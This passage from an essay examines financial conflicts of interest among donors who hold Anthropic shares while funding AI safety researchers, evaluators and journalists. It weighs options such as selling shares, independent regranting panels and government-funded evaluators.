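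Selling the shares resolves a financial conflict most completely. But selling was difficult while Anthropic was private, and the seller gives up any further gains and the hedge against rapid AI progress. Any voting rights also pass to a buyer who may care less about safety. Karnofsky once cited voting rights as one reason his wife didn't plan to sell all her shares. That reason is probably weaker now that the founders' control rests mainly on a separate share with no claim on profits.

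With independent regranting, a donor gives a panel a fixed sum and has no say in who receives it. SFF is only partly independent, since Tallinn could still adjust the amounts at the end of its 2025 round. A stricter version would give the panel five years of funding upfront, in cash rather than shares. Neither an angry donor nor a falling share price could then affect a watchdog's budget during that time.

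A foundation that owns Anthropic shares and wants to fund the company's critics would probably do best to sell enough shares to cover several years of those grants and let an independent panel award them. It can keep its other shares to fund causes such as malaria, where the recipients have no duty to judge Anthropic.

### Influence over both the industry and its oversight

Even without any bias, a few donors would have a great deal of power that nobody voted to give them, and the public couldn't remove them if they funded the wrong things. The same small group helped start Anthropic and funds safety researchers, policy fellows, evaluators and some of the journalists who cover AI. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the 2025 funding for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. The centre says donors have no control over its reporting.

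David Sacks went further and accused Anthropic of seeking rules in its own favour through a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their fears. That is probably true, but sincere people can also have too much influence over their regulators.

The donors' main defence is that hardly anyone else would pay for this work early on. Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety about a decade ago, before most governments took an interest. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna* reports that Tuna told the Associated Press that few other donors seemed to ask how to do the most good when she began giving. If the couple had waited for more funders, much of the field might not have existed when governments started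 looking for experts.

This is a good answer for 2017, but it is less convincing now that other funders are available. METR's supporters include the UK government's AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. Coefficient Giving has raised more than $300 million from other donors, but most of that went to global health, so the money did little to spread control over AI safety.

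New money could concentrate influence further. Stan reports that a possible $40 billion a year in giving depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. AI companies planning their own giving haven't decided how open they will be about it, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that business success had taught them how to give.

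Governments could reduce the donors' power by paying evaluators with fees charged to every frontier developer. Voters would then have some say over who checks the companies, and no evaluator would depend on a shareholder's goodwill. But a government that wants its country to win the AI race may not welcome bad news either, and it could cut the budget of an evaluator that keeps finding problems. Private donors would still be useful for funding evaluators the government had dropped.
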